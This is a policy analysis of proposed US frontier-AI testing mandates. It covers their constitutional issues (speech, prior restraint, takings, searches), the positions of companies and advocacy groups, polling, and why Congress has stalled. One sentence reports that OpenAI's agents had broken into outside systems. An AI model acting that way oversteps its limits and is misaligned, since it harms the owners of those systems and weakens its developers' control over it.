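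*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), the most detailed study of model licensing, concludes that Congress could require approval before release if it included the right procedures. MIRI's governance team supervised the project. In its introduction to Mark's *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), the team describes the analysis as a starting point because the subject is outside its expertise.

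### Whether releasing a model is speech

The First Amendment bars Congress from abridging the freedom of speech. If releasing a model is not speech, a court would ask only whether Congress had a rational reason to regulate it, and a testing mandate would easily meet that standard.

The leading cases concern encryption. In the 1990s, export rules required Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, to get a license before publishing the source code of his encryption program. He won in the district court, and in 1999 an appeals panel agreed because programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another. The full appeals court then withdrew the panel's opinion to rehear the case, but the government loosened the rules before the rehearing, so the opinion binds no one. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the appeals court for Ohio and three other states also held that the First Amendment protects source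 code. It added that judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it.

Mark and Scher argue that the algorithms used to train a model probably qualify as speech but the weights do not, because engineers never discuss trillions of parameters one by one. They compare weights to object code, the version of a program that only a machine reads. The Bernstein panel left open whether object code is protected, although Mark and Scher write that the panel refused to protect it.

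A newer ruling helps the government more. New Jersey bans the distribution of files for 3D-printing guns to anyone without a manufacturer's license. In February 2026 the federal appeals court for the region upheld the dismissal of a challenge to the ban. The court wrote that the First Amendment does not cover "purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use", in a passage reproduced in Defense Distributed's *Application for Extension* (2026). In its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), the company argues that this contradicts *Junger*, under which courts first ask whether code communicates anything and consider its function only later. The company filed the petition in August, and New Jersey's response was due by September 11, according to the Supreme Court's docket (2026). Neither appeals court's rule binds judges in California, where most of the leading developers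 are.

A university laboratory that publishes a model's weights with a paper explaining how researchers can study them would have a good claim to protection under *Junger*. Under the New Jersey ruling, it would have to show an expressive use, and the paper would help it do so. A company that only sells access to a model would have a weaker claim based on the weights, so it would probably rely on the model's answers instead.

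Mark and Scher expect courts to protect text that a person writes with a model as that person's own speech. Readers have rights too, and in 1965 the Supreme Court upheld Americans' right to receive foreign propaganda by mail. FIRE, a free-speech group, warns against laws that push developers to restrict what their models can do or to deny people access to information. But Thayer (2026) argues in *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment* that recent Supreme Court decisions weaken the industry's claims. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, to hold that a chatbot's output is speech.

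AI agents are easier to regulate than chatbots. In 2000 an appeals court in New York held that a program that told customers when to trade currency futures was not protected speech. The seller had instructed customers to follow the program's signals mechanically. A model that breaks into computers on its own is more like that program than like a book.

### Whether waiting for approval is a prior restraint

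A prior restraint is a government order or licensing rule that stops speech before it happens. Courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. When the government tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers in 1971, two justices in the majority wrote that it had to show "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. A judge blocked a magazine article on the hydrogen bomb in 1979, but the government dropped that case after another publication printed similar information.

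Mark and Scher consider model licensing less suspect than an outright ban, because a license only sets conditions for release. The main case is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Ronald Freedman showed a film in Baltimore without first submitting it to the state's censors, and the Supreme Court threw out his conviction. The Court held that the censor bears the burden of proving that a film is unprotected. The censor must also either license the film or go to court within a short, fixed time, and the court must decide promptly.

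Romney's bill would meet only the deadline requirement, since it neither assigned the burden of proof nor mentioned a court. The American AI Security Act has a firmer deadline of 60 days, but that may still be too long. In 1968 the Supreme Court struck down a Chicago film ordinance that allowed 50 to 57 days of administrative review before a judge got involved. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill has no approval step, but disputes over the secretary's requests could delay a release indefinitely.

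The government's best answer is that *Freedman* concerned censors who judged films by their content. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court upheld a permit rule for large park events without requiring *Freedman*'s procedural safeguards, because the rule applied regardless of what anyone planned to say. Officials still needed clear standards, and applicants could go to court. A safety test that does not depend on the opinions in a model's output might qualify for the same treatment.

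In Bernstein's case, Judge Marilyn Hall Patel held in 1997 that the Commerce Department's encryption licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, in part because they singled out encryption programs. It did not matter to her ruling that companies exporting commercial software might have had no expressive purpose. A developer could similarly object that a law applying only to AI models singles out one kind of software.

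### How closely a court would look

If a court decided that releasing a model was speech, it would next ask whether the law depended on the content of that speech. A content-based rule faces strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. The government must show that it has a compelling interest and that the law is narrowly tailored to it. A content-neutral rule faces intermediate scrutiny, which requires an important interest and a reasonably close fit between the law and that interest.

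If the office in Romney's bill prohibited a model because it explains how to make a nerve agent, the developer would call the ban content-based, since officials objected to what the answers contain. The government would reply that it was regulating a capability. It could cite a 2001 ruling that let a judge forbid a website to post code for unlocking DVDs, because the law at issue targeted what the code did and not what it expressed. That argument fits hacking tests best, because testers can measure whether a model breaks into a network. It fits biology tests less well, because they usually measure how well the model explains something.

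Mark and Scher think a narrow mandate could survive even strict scrutiny. They rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let Congress ban training in peaceful dispute resolution for designated terrorist groups. The government did not have to show that an attack was imminent. But that law applied to people working with specific groups, whereas a release ban would keep a model from everyone, including biologists with good reasons to use it.

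Romney's comparison with a baseline would help the government show that its law was narrow, because information people could already find without a covered model would not count against the developer. Requiring developers to repair their models is harder to defend. Mark and Scher acknowledge that training a model to refuse dangerous requests can change its answers on unrelated subjects, so a developer could argue that the government was altering lawful speech.

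### Reports that companies must publish

The First Amendment also limits the government's power to compel speech, which includes requiring a company to publish something. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three standards. Strict scrutiny is the default. For commercial speech, which includes advertising, the *Central Hudson* test requires a law to directly advance a substantial government interest and demand no more than necessary. The most lenient test, *Zauderer*, allows the government to require factual, uncontroversial disclosures that are not unduly burdensome.

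The California law that xAI challenged requires developers to post a summary of their training data covering 12 topics, such as where the data came from and whether it includes personal information. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block it. He treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help customers choose between models, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). But he applied the *Central Hudson* test rather than the more lenient *Zauderer* test, and he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win in the end. xAI appealed, and CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) expected a decision later in 2026. A July brief in *XAI LLC v Bonta* (2026) argues that the appeals court should apply *Zauderer*.

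The safety framework required by the FRONTIER Act would include a company's own judgments about which capabilities are dangerous, not just facts about data. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked a California requirement that online services report on risks to children, because it forced businesses "to opine on" harmful content. Those reports were confidential, so sending a framework only to the Commerce Department might not avoid the same objection.

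The sponsors would have a good reply, since their bill lets each company choose its own thresholds and the court suggested in another 2024 case that a state could make social media companies disclose their existing moderation policies. That argument would weaken if the under secretary's minimum requirements dictated which dangers a company had to describe and in what terms.

### Trade secrets

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use, and trade secrets can count as property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the chemical company Monsanto objected when the Environmental Protection Agency used its pesticide data to evaluate rivals' products and planned to make some of it public. The Supreme Court held that this could be a taking for data submitted while the law promised confidentiality. It found no taking for data submitted after Congress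 had warned companies about disclosure, because they had knowingly traded the data for permission to sell pesticides.

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would require developers to hand over weights and training data as a condition of selling a model. The government would argue that developers had notice and could decide whether to enter the market. But the bill would take effect immediately and cover models trained before it passed, which weakens that argument. Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator* identifies the same problem in California's law.

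In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), an appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to give the state the ingredient lists for each brand and allowed officials to publish them. The court did not accept that the right to sell cigarettes in the state was a fair exchange for these trade secrets. The Supreme Court took a similar view in 2015, ruling that the government could not demand part of a farmer's raisin crop as a condition of selling the rest. The Court distinguished *Monsanto* partly because pesticides are dangerous, so a lawsuit over S. 2938 might depend on whether a judge considered frontier models similarly dangerous.

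Secret testing is much less likely to be a taking than publication, because weights keep most of their value if only the Energy Department has a copy. A company claiming a taking would also have to identify its secrets specifically. Judge Bernal found xAI's claim too abstract, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. A company that won would usually receive money from the government, and the testing program could continue.

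### Demands for records

The Fourth Amendment bans unreasonable searches, and it protects business records as well as homes. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that let police inspect hotel guest registers on demand. Owners who refused faced up to six months in jail. The Court objected that they had no chance to ask a neutral decision maker to review a demand before they were punished.

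S. 2938 has the same defect, since the daily fine could build up while a developer disputed a request in court. Sixty days of litigation would expose the developer to at least $60 million in fines. Since 1908 the Supreme Court has also held that a law may not set penalties so high that people are afraid to challenge it in court.

The government could answer a Fourth Amendment objection by noting that agencies routinely demand records by subpoena, and that courts enforce those demands if they are relevant and reasonably specific. It could also cite the exception that allows warrantless inspections in closely regulated industries, but *Patel* recognized only four, including gun dealing and mining. AI development would be hard to add because it has little history of federal regulation.

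Private audits could also raise a Fourth Amendment question. In 1989 the Supreme Court held that drug tests by private railroads counted as government searches because federal rules required or encouraged them, but it upheld the tests as reasonable. A court might treat an independent verification organization's access to a developer's records the same way.

### Congress, agencies and private auditors

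Congress can regulate interstate commerce, including local activity that substantially affects it in the aggregate. In 2005 the Supreme Court applied this rule to marijuana that patients grew at home for their own use. Frontier models run on chips and electricity from many states, and their developers sell access nationwide, so a Commerce Clause challenge to mandatory testing would probably fail.

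S. 2938 has a narrower reach because it uses federal gun law's definition of interstate commerce, which excludes trade between two places in one state even if it passes through another. A laboratory serving only Californians from a Nevada data center might therefore be exempt. Congress probably has the power to cover models that companies use only internally, though the bill's wording leaves some doubt about whether it covers them.

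Congress may let agencies fill in details if it gives them an "intelligible principle", and courts almost always find one. The FRONTIER Act's instruction to weigh benefits against catastrophic risk is loose but would probably be enough. Giving government power to private parties is constitutionally riskier. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers set wages for their competitors. In 2025, however, it upheld a federal phone subsidy program that relied on a private company's financial projections, because the agency kept the final decision. IVOs could likewise only recommend changes, and the Commerce Department would issue the orders. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, sees private auditors as a possible check on officials who might use safety claims against companies they dislike.

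Agencies have less freedom to interpret laws broadly than they once did. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that courts should no longer defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. If the Energy Department decided that "participate" in S. 2938 meant passing its tests, a court could reject that reading. The Court also requires clear authorization from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance. For that reason, Mark and Scher conclude that licensing would need a new law. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, makes a similar point about the June draft of the auditing scheme, which did not clearly let officials order a developer to fix a weakness.

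The June export order against Anthropic relied on a law written for another purpose. Export rules can treat the "release" of technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. But *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in Harvard Law Review, notes that a person who sends Fable a question never sees its weights or source code. In 2016 the Commerce Department wrote that potential access to a technology is not a release. The department could respond that rivals can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal authority plausible and the facts unclear. An Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech, sued a week before the department lifted the controls, according to War on the Rocks.

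### Deadlines, court orders and bans

Under the cases above, some of the bills' methods of stopping a release would hold up better in court than others, assuming the government can show a serious danger.

| Design | If release is not speech | If release is speech |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline, then release by default (American AI Security Act) | Very likely to survive | Could survive as a content-neutral permit; 60 days is probably too long under *Freedman* |
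| Order from a judge (Anthropic's draft) | Very likely to survive | Best procedure, but the government may need proof of immediate and irreparable harm |
| Open-ended pause (Sanders–Casar bill) | Likely to survive, apart from vague criminal terms | Probably unconstitutional for models that pose no specific danger |

Release by default helps the government's constitutional case because a delay by the government cannot become a permanent ban. The part of Gottheimer's bill most vulnerable to challenge would be the wait for required repairs, which may have no time limit.

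A judge's order blocking a release is still a prior restraint, as it was in the Pentagon Papers case, but the government must produce evidence before the judge issues it. Under the FRONTIER Act, an emergency order would come first and a judge would examine the evidence later. That sequence is acceptable for ordinary products. In 1908 the Supreme Court let Chicago destroy spoiled poultry before its owner had a hearing, because the owner could sue afterward. A developer that persuaded a court to treat its model as speech would have a strong objection to waiting up to 37 days before a judge could examine the evidence.

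The Sanders–Casar pause applies mainly to development, which looks more like industrial activity than speech. But Mark and Scher warn that a moratorium would come close to a classic prior restraint if the First Amendment protects AI. The bill's prison terms also raise a vagueness problem, because a criminal law must be clear about what it forbids, and developers could not easily apply the definition of superintelligence before training. xAI's vagueness claim against California's law failed at an early stage, but that law specifically lists what a company must disclose.

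### Which objections are most serious

Legal writers disagree about which obstacle is most serious. Mark and Scher expect slow rulemaking to hinder licensing more than the First Amendment will, since a model can become obsolete before a rule for it is written. Yet they spend much of their paper on speech and advise Congress to assume that courts will give models strong First Amendment protection. FIRE objects to the burden on speech, while Sokhansanj and Arnold emphasize compelled reporting, which companies have already challenged successfully in court.

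The table lists speech first because a successful free-speech challenge could void an entire testing mandate. Mark and Scher include no section on takings or searches, so the lower rows on those issues depend on how directly the cases apply.

| Objection, most serious first | Bills most exposed | Drafting choice that reduces the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before release restrains speech | Sanders–Casar, Romney, American AI Security Act | Measure dangerous capabilities only; make the government go to court to extend a delay |
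| Public reports compel speech | FRONTIER Act | Require test results and procedures, and leave out opinions on contested risks |
| An agency goes beyond the statute | Hawley–Blumenthal, FRONTIER Act | Spell out when officials can block a model or order repairs |
| Record demands allow no prior review | Hawley–Blumenthal | Suspend fines while a judge considers a good-faith challenge |
| Disclosure takes trade secrets | Hawley–Blumenthal | Keep materials confidential; give notice before covering existing models |
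| Private auditors hold government power | FRONTIER Act | Leave final decisions to officials |
| Congress lacks power over commerce | None seriously | Tie coverage to sales, chips or cloud services |

The testing period most likely to survive a court challenge could be too short for testers. In 1971 the Supreme Court gave customs officials 14 days to start a court case after seizing allegedly obscene photographs, and gave judges 60 days to finish it. METR had more than 14 days to test OpenAI's o3. Congress could allow 30 days for testing and then require the government to ask a judge for more time. The NSA could continue its tests while the judge decided.

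## What companies, civil-society groups and AI safety advocates want

By late 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and most of the large AI safety groups were asking Congress for mandatory testing. They disagreed about what should happen after a bad result, and the companies rarely endorsed a mandatory federal bill. H.R. 9497, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google supported in 2024, would have kept testing voluntary.

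### OpenAI: a required test without a veto

In May 2023, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models. Two years later, he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous".

OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (June 2026) proposes requiring CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before their public release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but not block a model, and the developer would publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Gottheimer's bill has a similar deadline, but it would generally make the NSA's recommendations binding.

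The duty would begin only once CAISI had "sufficient technical expertise and operational capacity", and the company did not propose who would decide when CAISI had met that condition. CAISI has about $10 million a year, so the wait could be long. Large developers would also hire auditors every year, and CAISI-certified assessors would periodically examine internal use and progress toward AI systems that build their successors.

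OpenAI called for mandatory national AI safety rules on September 9, after its own agents had broken into outside systems (Reuters, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, 2026). Chris Lehane, its global affairs chief, said the rules should be based on capability (*The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, 2026). He also wanted governments to agree on when development should slow or stop, but did not propose who would enforce such a limit.

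Lehane endorsed four California bills by number but no federal bill. He wrote only that OpenAI expected to support legislation that "materially raises the safety bar" and that Congress should act before it adjourned. His support for state laws was a change for OpenAI, which had warned California's governor in August 2025 that a patchwork of state rules could slow innovation without improving safety (OpenAI, 2025). Lehane wrote that the company had reconsidered some bills after the recent jump in capabilities. OpenAI still wants Congress to displace state laws on frontier risks once a federal framework is in place.

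### Anthropic: a power to block, with limits

Anthropic's Dario Amodei told senators in July 2023 that new models should have to pass safety tests before release, but the company concentrated on disclosure laws for much of the next three years. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the risks were still so unclear in 2023 and 2024 that detailed rules might have created useless paperwork and missed the real dangers. He changed his mind after Mythos showed how well a model could find and exploit software flaws. He now wants a system like the Federal Aviation Administration's, in which the government can block or reverse a release that fails a safety review.

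The framework Anthropic (2026) published in June covers biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Its threshold is 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in most of the bills, but a developer must also meet a revenue or spending test to be covered. Within six months of enactment, each covered developer would have to engage an outside evaluator with access to its models and unredacted risk reports.

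The evaluator would publish a review and could openly disagree with the developer. To keep developers from choosing lenient evaluators, an agency could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

The framework is more tentative about blocking than Amodei's essay and lists several options. Under one, an agency could fine a company, bar its further releases or restrict its existing models. As a safeguard, Anthropic suggests letting the agency act only on listed violations, such as a missing report, an evaluator with too little access, or an evaluation that found a significant risk of catastrophe, and not on officials' own estimate of the danger. This would make it harder to punish a company for political reasons, but the agency might be unable to correct a qualified evaluator's honest mistake.

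The draft bill that Anthropic took to Congress in October was narrower, since only a judge could stop a model, and only for an imminent danger. It would also override some state laws, CNA reported. In June, Anthropic had opposed preemption unless the federal law matched the strongest measures in its framework. A spokesperson said the draft represented the framework's proposals. That is fair for the outside evaluations, but the reported terms on blocking models and overriding state law fall short of what the company published in June.

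### Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* proposes an industry-funded regulator under federal supervision, called a frontier AI regulatory organization, and compares it to the bodies that set rules for stockbrokers and the electric grid. The organization would write safety standards and verify "independent, voluntary audits" (Walker, 2026, *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*).

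Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, published his own proposal in July, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that polices brokers. Developers would at first share models voluntarily up to 30 days before release, Axios reported in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Evaluations would become mandatory later, according to The Decoder.

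The law requires nearly every firm that sells securities to the public to join FINRA, which can fine or expel its members. A voluntary AI body would lack that power. Fortune (2026) relayed a report that the administration was considering a body of this kind under the Securities and Exchange Commission, the only federal agency with explicit authority to delegate powers to a self-regulator. Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, praised Hassabis's idea, according to Peers in *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support*, but their praise did not commit either company to supporting a bill.

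Microsoft's requests have become less specific. In May 2023 its president, Brad Smith, called for a new agency and for licenses to operate the most powerful AI tools (Treasury & Risk (2023)). That September, Smith (2023) told Blumenthal and Hawley that their licensing framework was "a strong and positive step". In July 2026 he said the government lacked the tools it needed, but advised it not to be "heavy-handed" (Fortune (2026)).

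Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's xAI signed voluntary testing agreements with CAISI on May 5, 2026. Developers can give CAISI versions of their models with weaker safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. So xAI accepts some government testing, even though it is suing California over disclosure.

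Meta has focused more on open release and limiting new rules. In July 2025 it refused to sign the European Union's voluntary code for general-purpose AI models, which its global affairs chief called an overreach. xAI signed only the code's chapter on safety and security.

### What the companies did about a real bill

In 2024, Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, a testing mandate that had a real chance of becoming law. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to test them, write safety plans, keep the ability to shut them down, and eventually hire outside auditors. OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government, although it had no mandatory federal bill to cite.

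Anthropic first asked the sponsor of California's SB 1047 to remove provisions that allowed enforcement before any harm had occurred. After the bill was amended, Anthropic wrote that the benefits probably outweighed the costs, but it did not formally endorse the bill. Elon Musk supported it. Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

A month after Altman asked senators for licensing, Time magazine reported that OpenAI had lobbied EU officials not to classify its general-purpose models as high-risk. Altman could consistently support licensing only the few most capable models, so the lobbying does not prove that his request was insincere. His 2025 testimony against government approval is harder to reconcile with that request.

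### Trade associations, investors and open-model developers

In a July 2026 letter, the Business Software Alliance (BSA), whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, asked the Senate Commerce Committee to support CAISI and a single national standard that preempts state laws (BSA 2026). It wanted frontier rules to target "material national security risks" and leave less advanced models alone. Two months later OpenAI was urging the states to keep legislating, so a trade association's requests to Congress may differ from what its members say themselves.

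Investors are divided. Ashton Kutcher and Chamath Palihapitiya praised Hassabis's proposal, according to Peers. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has argued that the law should regulate harmful uses of AI rather than its development, an approach that leaves little room for testing a general-purpose model before release.

Developers of open models have particular reason to worry about conditions on release because they cannot stop users from removing a filter that a tester has demanded. Mozilla organized a 2023 statement arguing that openness makes AI safer because more people can inspect the models. Lehane noted that OpenAI had signed a more recent letter supporting open weights, and warned against letting frontier policy become "open-weights policy by another name".

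### The September letter to Senate leaders

On September 16, 2026, 20 organizations and five individuals wrote to the Senate's majority and minority leaders, John Thune and Chuck Schumer. The signers included Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode AI and the Future of Life Institute. Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative group, also signed.

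They asked for standards that the government writes and can enforce, mandatory independent evaluation, and federal minimum requirements that states can exceed. The letter names no bill, and none of the main bills clearly meets all three requests. For example, the FRONTIER Act would let each developer write its own safety framework, subject to federal minimums. Gottheimer's bill would require a review before release but not before internal use.

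Several signers had supported specific bills before. Encode and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund were among the sponsors of SB 1047, and Americans for Responsible Innovation had endorsed both H.R. 9497 and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. When it endorsed the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, its president noted that Congress had spent much of the previous year debating whether to eliminate AI rules altogether (MacKenzie).

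Safety advocates disagree mainly over whether testing is enough. The Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause on the largest training runs in 2023. In October 2025 it organized a statement demanding a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and until the public strongly supports building it. The institute still signed the letter, which asks for neither a pause nor a ban. A testing law could serve the institute's larger goal if officials used the results to justify a halt.

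MIRI wants an international agreement to stop the development of superintelligence. Its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, signed the letter as an individual. MIRI's post on the Hawley–Blumenthal bill explains why a group with that aim would support a modest testing law. The law would show that the United States is serious about regulating its own companies, which would make American negotiators more credible abroad. But a test that starts at release does little to address the concerns of advocates who think a dangerous model could do harm before anyone outside the company sees it.

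### Civil-rights, consumer and labor groups

Groups that work on discrimination, privacy and jobs often object that frontier testing leaves out the harms their members already face. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law has backed Sen. Ed Markey's AI Civil Rights Act, which would require independent audits of algorithms used in decisions about jobs, housing and credit. No union signed the September letter. The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, published AI priorities in October 2025 that center on collective bargaining, worker protections and transparency.

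An article in Tech Policy Press criticizes Google's plan for giving frontier risks a new regulator while leaving more familiar harms largely to existing law. Fatima Faisal Khan, an analyst at the Institute for Security and Technology, noticed the same gap in OpenAI's blueprint, which omits privacy, discrimination, fraud and lost jobs. She considers the narrow scope defensible, since it covers the area where catastrophes would happen, but also convenient for companies, because most regulation of AI products today concerns the omitted harms.

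Romney and his colleagues argued in 2024 that a bill could cover frontier risks and leave the rest to other laws without harming anyone's cause. Scope becomes a source of conflict when the bill also preempts state laws. If Congress required pathogen tests and in return canceled state rules on hiring software, civil-rights groups would lose protections and gain only a test that has no bearing on hiring.

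### Free-market critics

The Cato Institute accepts more government involvement than its reputation might suggest. In June 2026 it welcomed a larger CAISI as a way to give officials expertise, and it praised the Great American AI Act draft for requiring companies to publish their safety plans. Regulators could then check those plans after an accident and punish a company that had lied or been careless.

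Cato objects to "overly prescriptive pre-release vetting" and worries that licensing auditors would let the industry capture the process. It also treats the June export order that shut down Anthropic's newest models as a warning about officials acting without settled rules. The episode can also be used to argue for a mandate, because a statute that set a deadline and allowed an appeal would give companies more certainty than an improvised order.

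| Organization | Testing it would accept | Power to stop a release | Named proposal it has backed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its own tests, yearly audits and a CAISI evaluation | No | H.R. 9497 (voluntary) |
| Anthropic | Its own tests and outside evaluators | Yes, with limits on the agency | H.R. 9497 (voluntary) |
| Google | Voluntary audits; Hassabis would make evaluations mandatory later | None while review is voluntary | H.R. 9497 (voluntary) |
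| Microsoft | Voluntary CAISI tests | Asked for licensing in 2023 | 2023 Blumenthal–Hawley framework |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Mandatory independent evaluation | Wants enforceable federal standards | H.R. 9497; Hawley–Blumenthal bill |
| MIRI | Government evaluation, including before internal use | Wants an international halt | Hawley–Blumenthal bill |
| Cato Institute | CAISI research and audited disclosure | Wary of vetting before release | Parts of the Great American AI Act draft |

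### What polls asked

Polls show broad support for AI safety rules, but the results depend on the question. In a spring 2025 survey of 3,128 American adults by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, 80 percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9 percent wanted it to prioritize speed even if that meant fewer rules. About seven in ten thought independent experts should run safety tests, and about half thought the government should.

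That fall, the Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 adults, and 64 percent said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. The institute campaigns for such a ban. Respondents could agree without having a view on any particular test.

Polls on SB 1047 got opposite results when they described the bill differently. Supporters described safety tests meant to prevent disasters and found large majorities in favor. The California Chamber of Commerce described a new state bureaucracy that could impose heavy fines on start-ups, and found more people opposed than in favor. A voter who supports "testing" in general might not support a 60-day wait or a ten-year prison term.

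### Delay and competition with China

Opponents of a mandate argue that every week of review helps Chinese developers catch up. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average since 2023. A 60-day review would use up more than a quarter of that lead if all work stopped in the meantime.

A review before release would hold up only the release. The company could keep training its next model, and foreign rivals could not copy an unreleased model by collecting its answers. But if a new model would add $10 million a day in revenue, a 60-day delay would still cost its developer $600 million.

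Under voluntary testing, a developer that waits for testers may lose customers to an American competitor that doesn't. A mandate would delay both. The argument about competition with China is stronger against an open-ended pause on development than against mandatory testing, because a pause would stop research as well as releases.

### Whether the tests are ready

Khan, an analyst at the Institute for Security and Technology, points out that there is no accepted way to measure loss of control or AI's progress in improving itself, two of the dangers OpenAI wants CAISI to evaluate. She also compares the problem of defining a reportable AI incident to the one officials faced under a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks. Four years after Congress passed that law, they had not settled which incidents companies must report.

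Supporters reply that waiting for perfect tests means continuing to release models without them. Anthropic concedes that a mature market for independent evaluators does not exist yet, and would have developers test their own models until one does. Congress could also start with cyberattacks, where testers can observe whether a model breaks into a system, and add other tests as they improve.

The Institute for Security and Technology warns that Congress could preempt working state laws years before the federal tests exist. OpenAI would preempt state laws only with a federal framework "in place", but a framework can be law while CAISI is still hiring. A bill could avoid this gap by delaying preemption until CAISI had completed a set number of evaluations.

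### Advantage to large firms

A testing rule can protect established companies from new competitors that cannot afford to comply, an effect known as a regulatory moat. Fortune (2026) quoted an expert who raised the possibility that OpenAI was seeking this advantage when it asked California in August to strengthen its AI safety law. If compliance costs $5 million a year, that is 0.025% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in revenue, but a sixth for a start-up with $30 million.

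Lehane and Anthropic answer that only a few rich developers should be covered. That would help start-ups until they neared the threshold for coverage, where Khan says the requirements would act as "a tollbooth". It would also leave dangerous models from small developers untested. Congress could instead pay to test small developers' models that cross a capability threshold.

Influence over the tests may matter more than their cost. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop its measurements with the companies it will evaluate. Khan warns that "a neutral statute sitting on industry-authored benchmarks is, in effect, an industry regime." She suggests that, because there are only about five frontier laboratories, government testers could do the work themselves. This would avoid creating a private market of auditors paid by the developers.

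### False assurance from a passed test

A model that passes may still be dangerous, and people may trust it too much. If 10 of 100 new models are dangerous and a test catches seven of them without failing any safe ones, three of the 93 models that pass are dangerous. The test has cut the risk from 10 percent to about 3 percent, but a hospital that treats a pass as proof of safety and drops its own precautions could end up worse off.

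Critics also fear that companies would cite a passed evaluation as a defense in court. Under Anthropic's framework, compliance would bring no immunity or presumption against liability under state law. OpenAI opposes "blanket safe harbors", or general protection from lawsuits. Khan calls that "a stance rather than a standard" because OpenAI does not specify how careful a developer has to be. A bill would have to settle whether passing protects the developer or only counts as evidence that it took care. A jury that heard about the pass without an explanation of its limits might not see the difference.

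## Why no testing mandate has passed Congress

Neither chamber has voted on a bill that would require tests of frontier models, and no committee has approved one. Committees have taken testimony on AI risk since 2023, but none is known to have held a hearing on the text of such a bill. S. 3312, the self-certification bill, advanced further than any other compulsory proposal. The Senate Commerce Committee approved it in July 2024, but it would not have covered most frontier models.

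| Bill | Introduced | Time left in that Congress | Committee vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 3312 (Thune–Klobuchar) | Nov 2023 | 13 months | Approved July 2024 |
| S. 5616 (Romney) | Dec 19, 2024 | 15 days | None |
| S. 2938 (Hawley–Blumenthal) | Sept 29, 2025 | 15 months | None |
| FRONTIER Act and AI Kill Switch Act | July 23, 2026 | 5 months | None |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sept 23, 2026 | 3 months | None |
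| American AI Security Act | Nov 10, 2026 | 8 weeks | None |

The voluntary bills did better than the mandates, and committees approved four of them, but the three from 2024 expired without a floor vote. An explanation of why the mandates failed also has to account for Congress's failure to pass voluntary testing bills that hardly anyone opposed.

### Late bills and short calendars

Timing alone explains the failure of Romney's bill. It also hurt the July 2026 bills, since Congress was in recess in August and the House left in September for six weeks. But S. 2938 has been in the Senate Commerce Committee for 14 months, and committees can move much faster when they want to. The House Science Committee approved H.R. 9497 less than two weeks after its introduction.

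Part of the delay goes back to 2023, when Sen. Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, held nine private "AI Insight Forums" for senators. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) argue in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* that holding the forums in private left the press and public with little understanding of the proposals. Schumer blames Republicans for walking away from negotiations. Secrecy is a weak explanation, because Altman and Amodei both testified about testing or licensing in open hearings that year. The forums instead made spending a priority, and the working group Schumer had formed recommended at least $32 billion over three years for AI development and safeguards, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*.

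### Committees and their chairs

Sen. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, canceled an AI markup planned for before the August recess to focus on child safety legislation, Stan reports. In September he was negotiating his own bill with Thune and Klobuchar, so Hawley and Blumenthal's bill waited in his committee.

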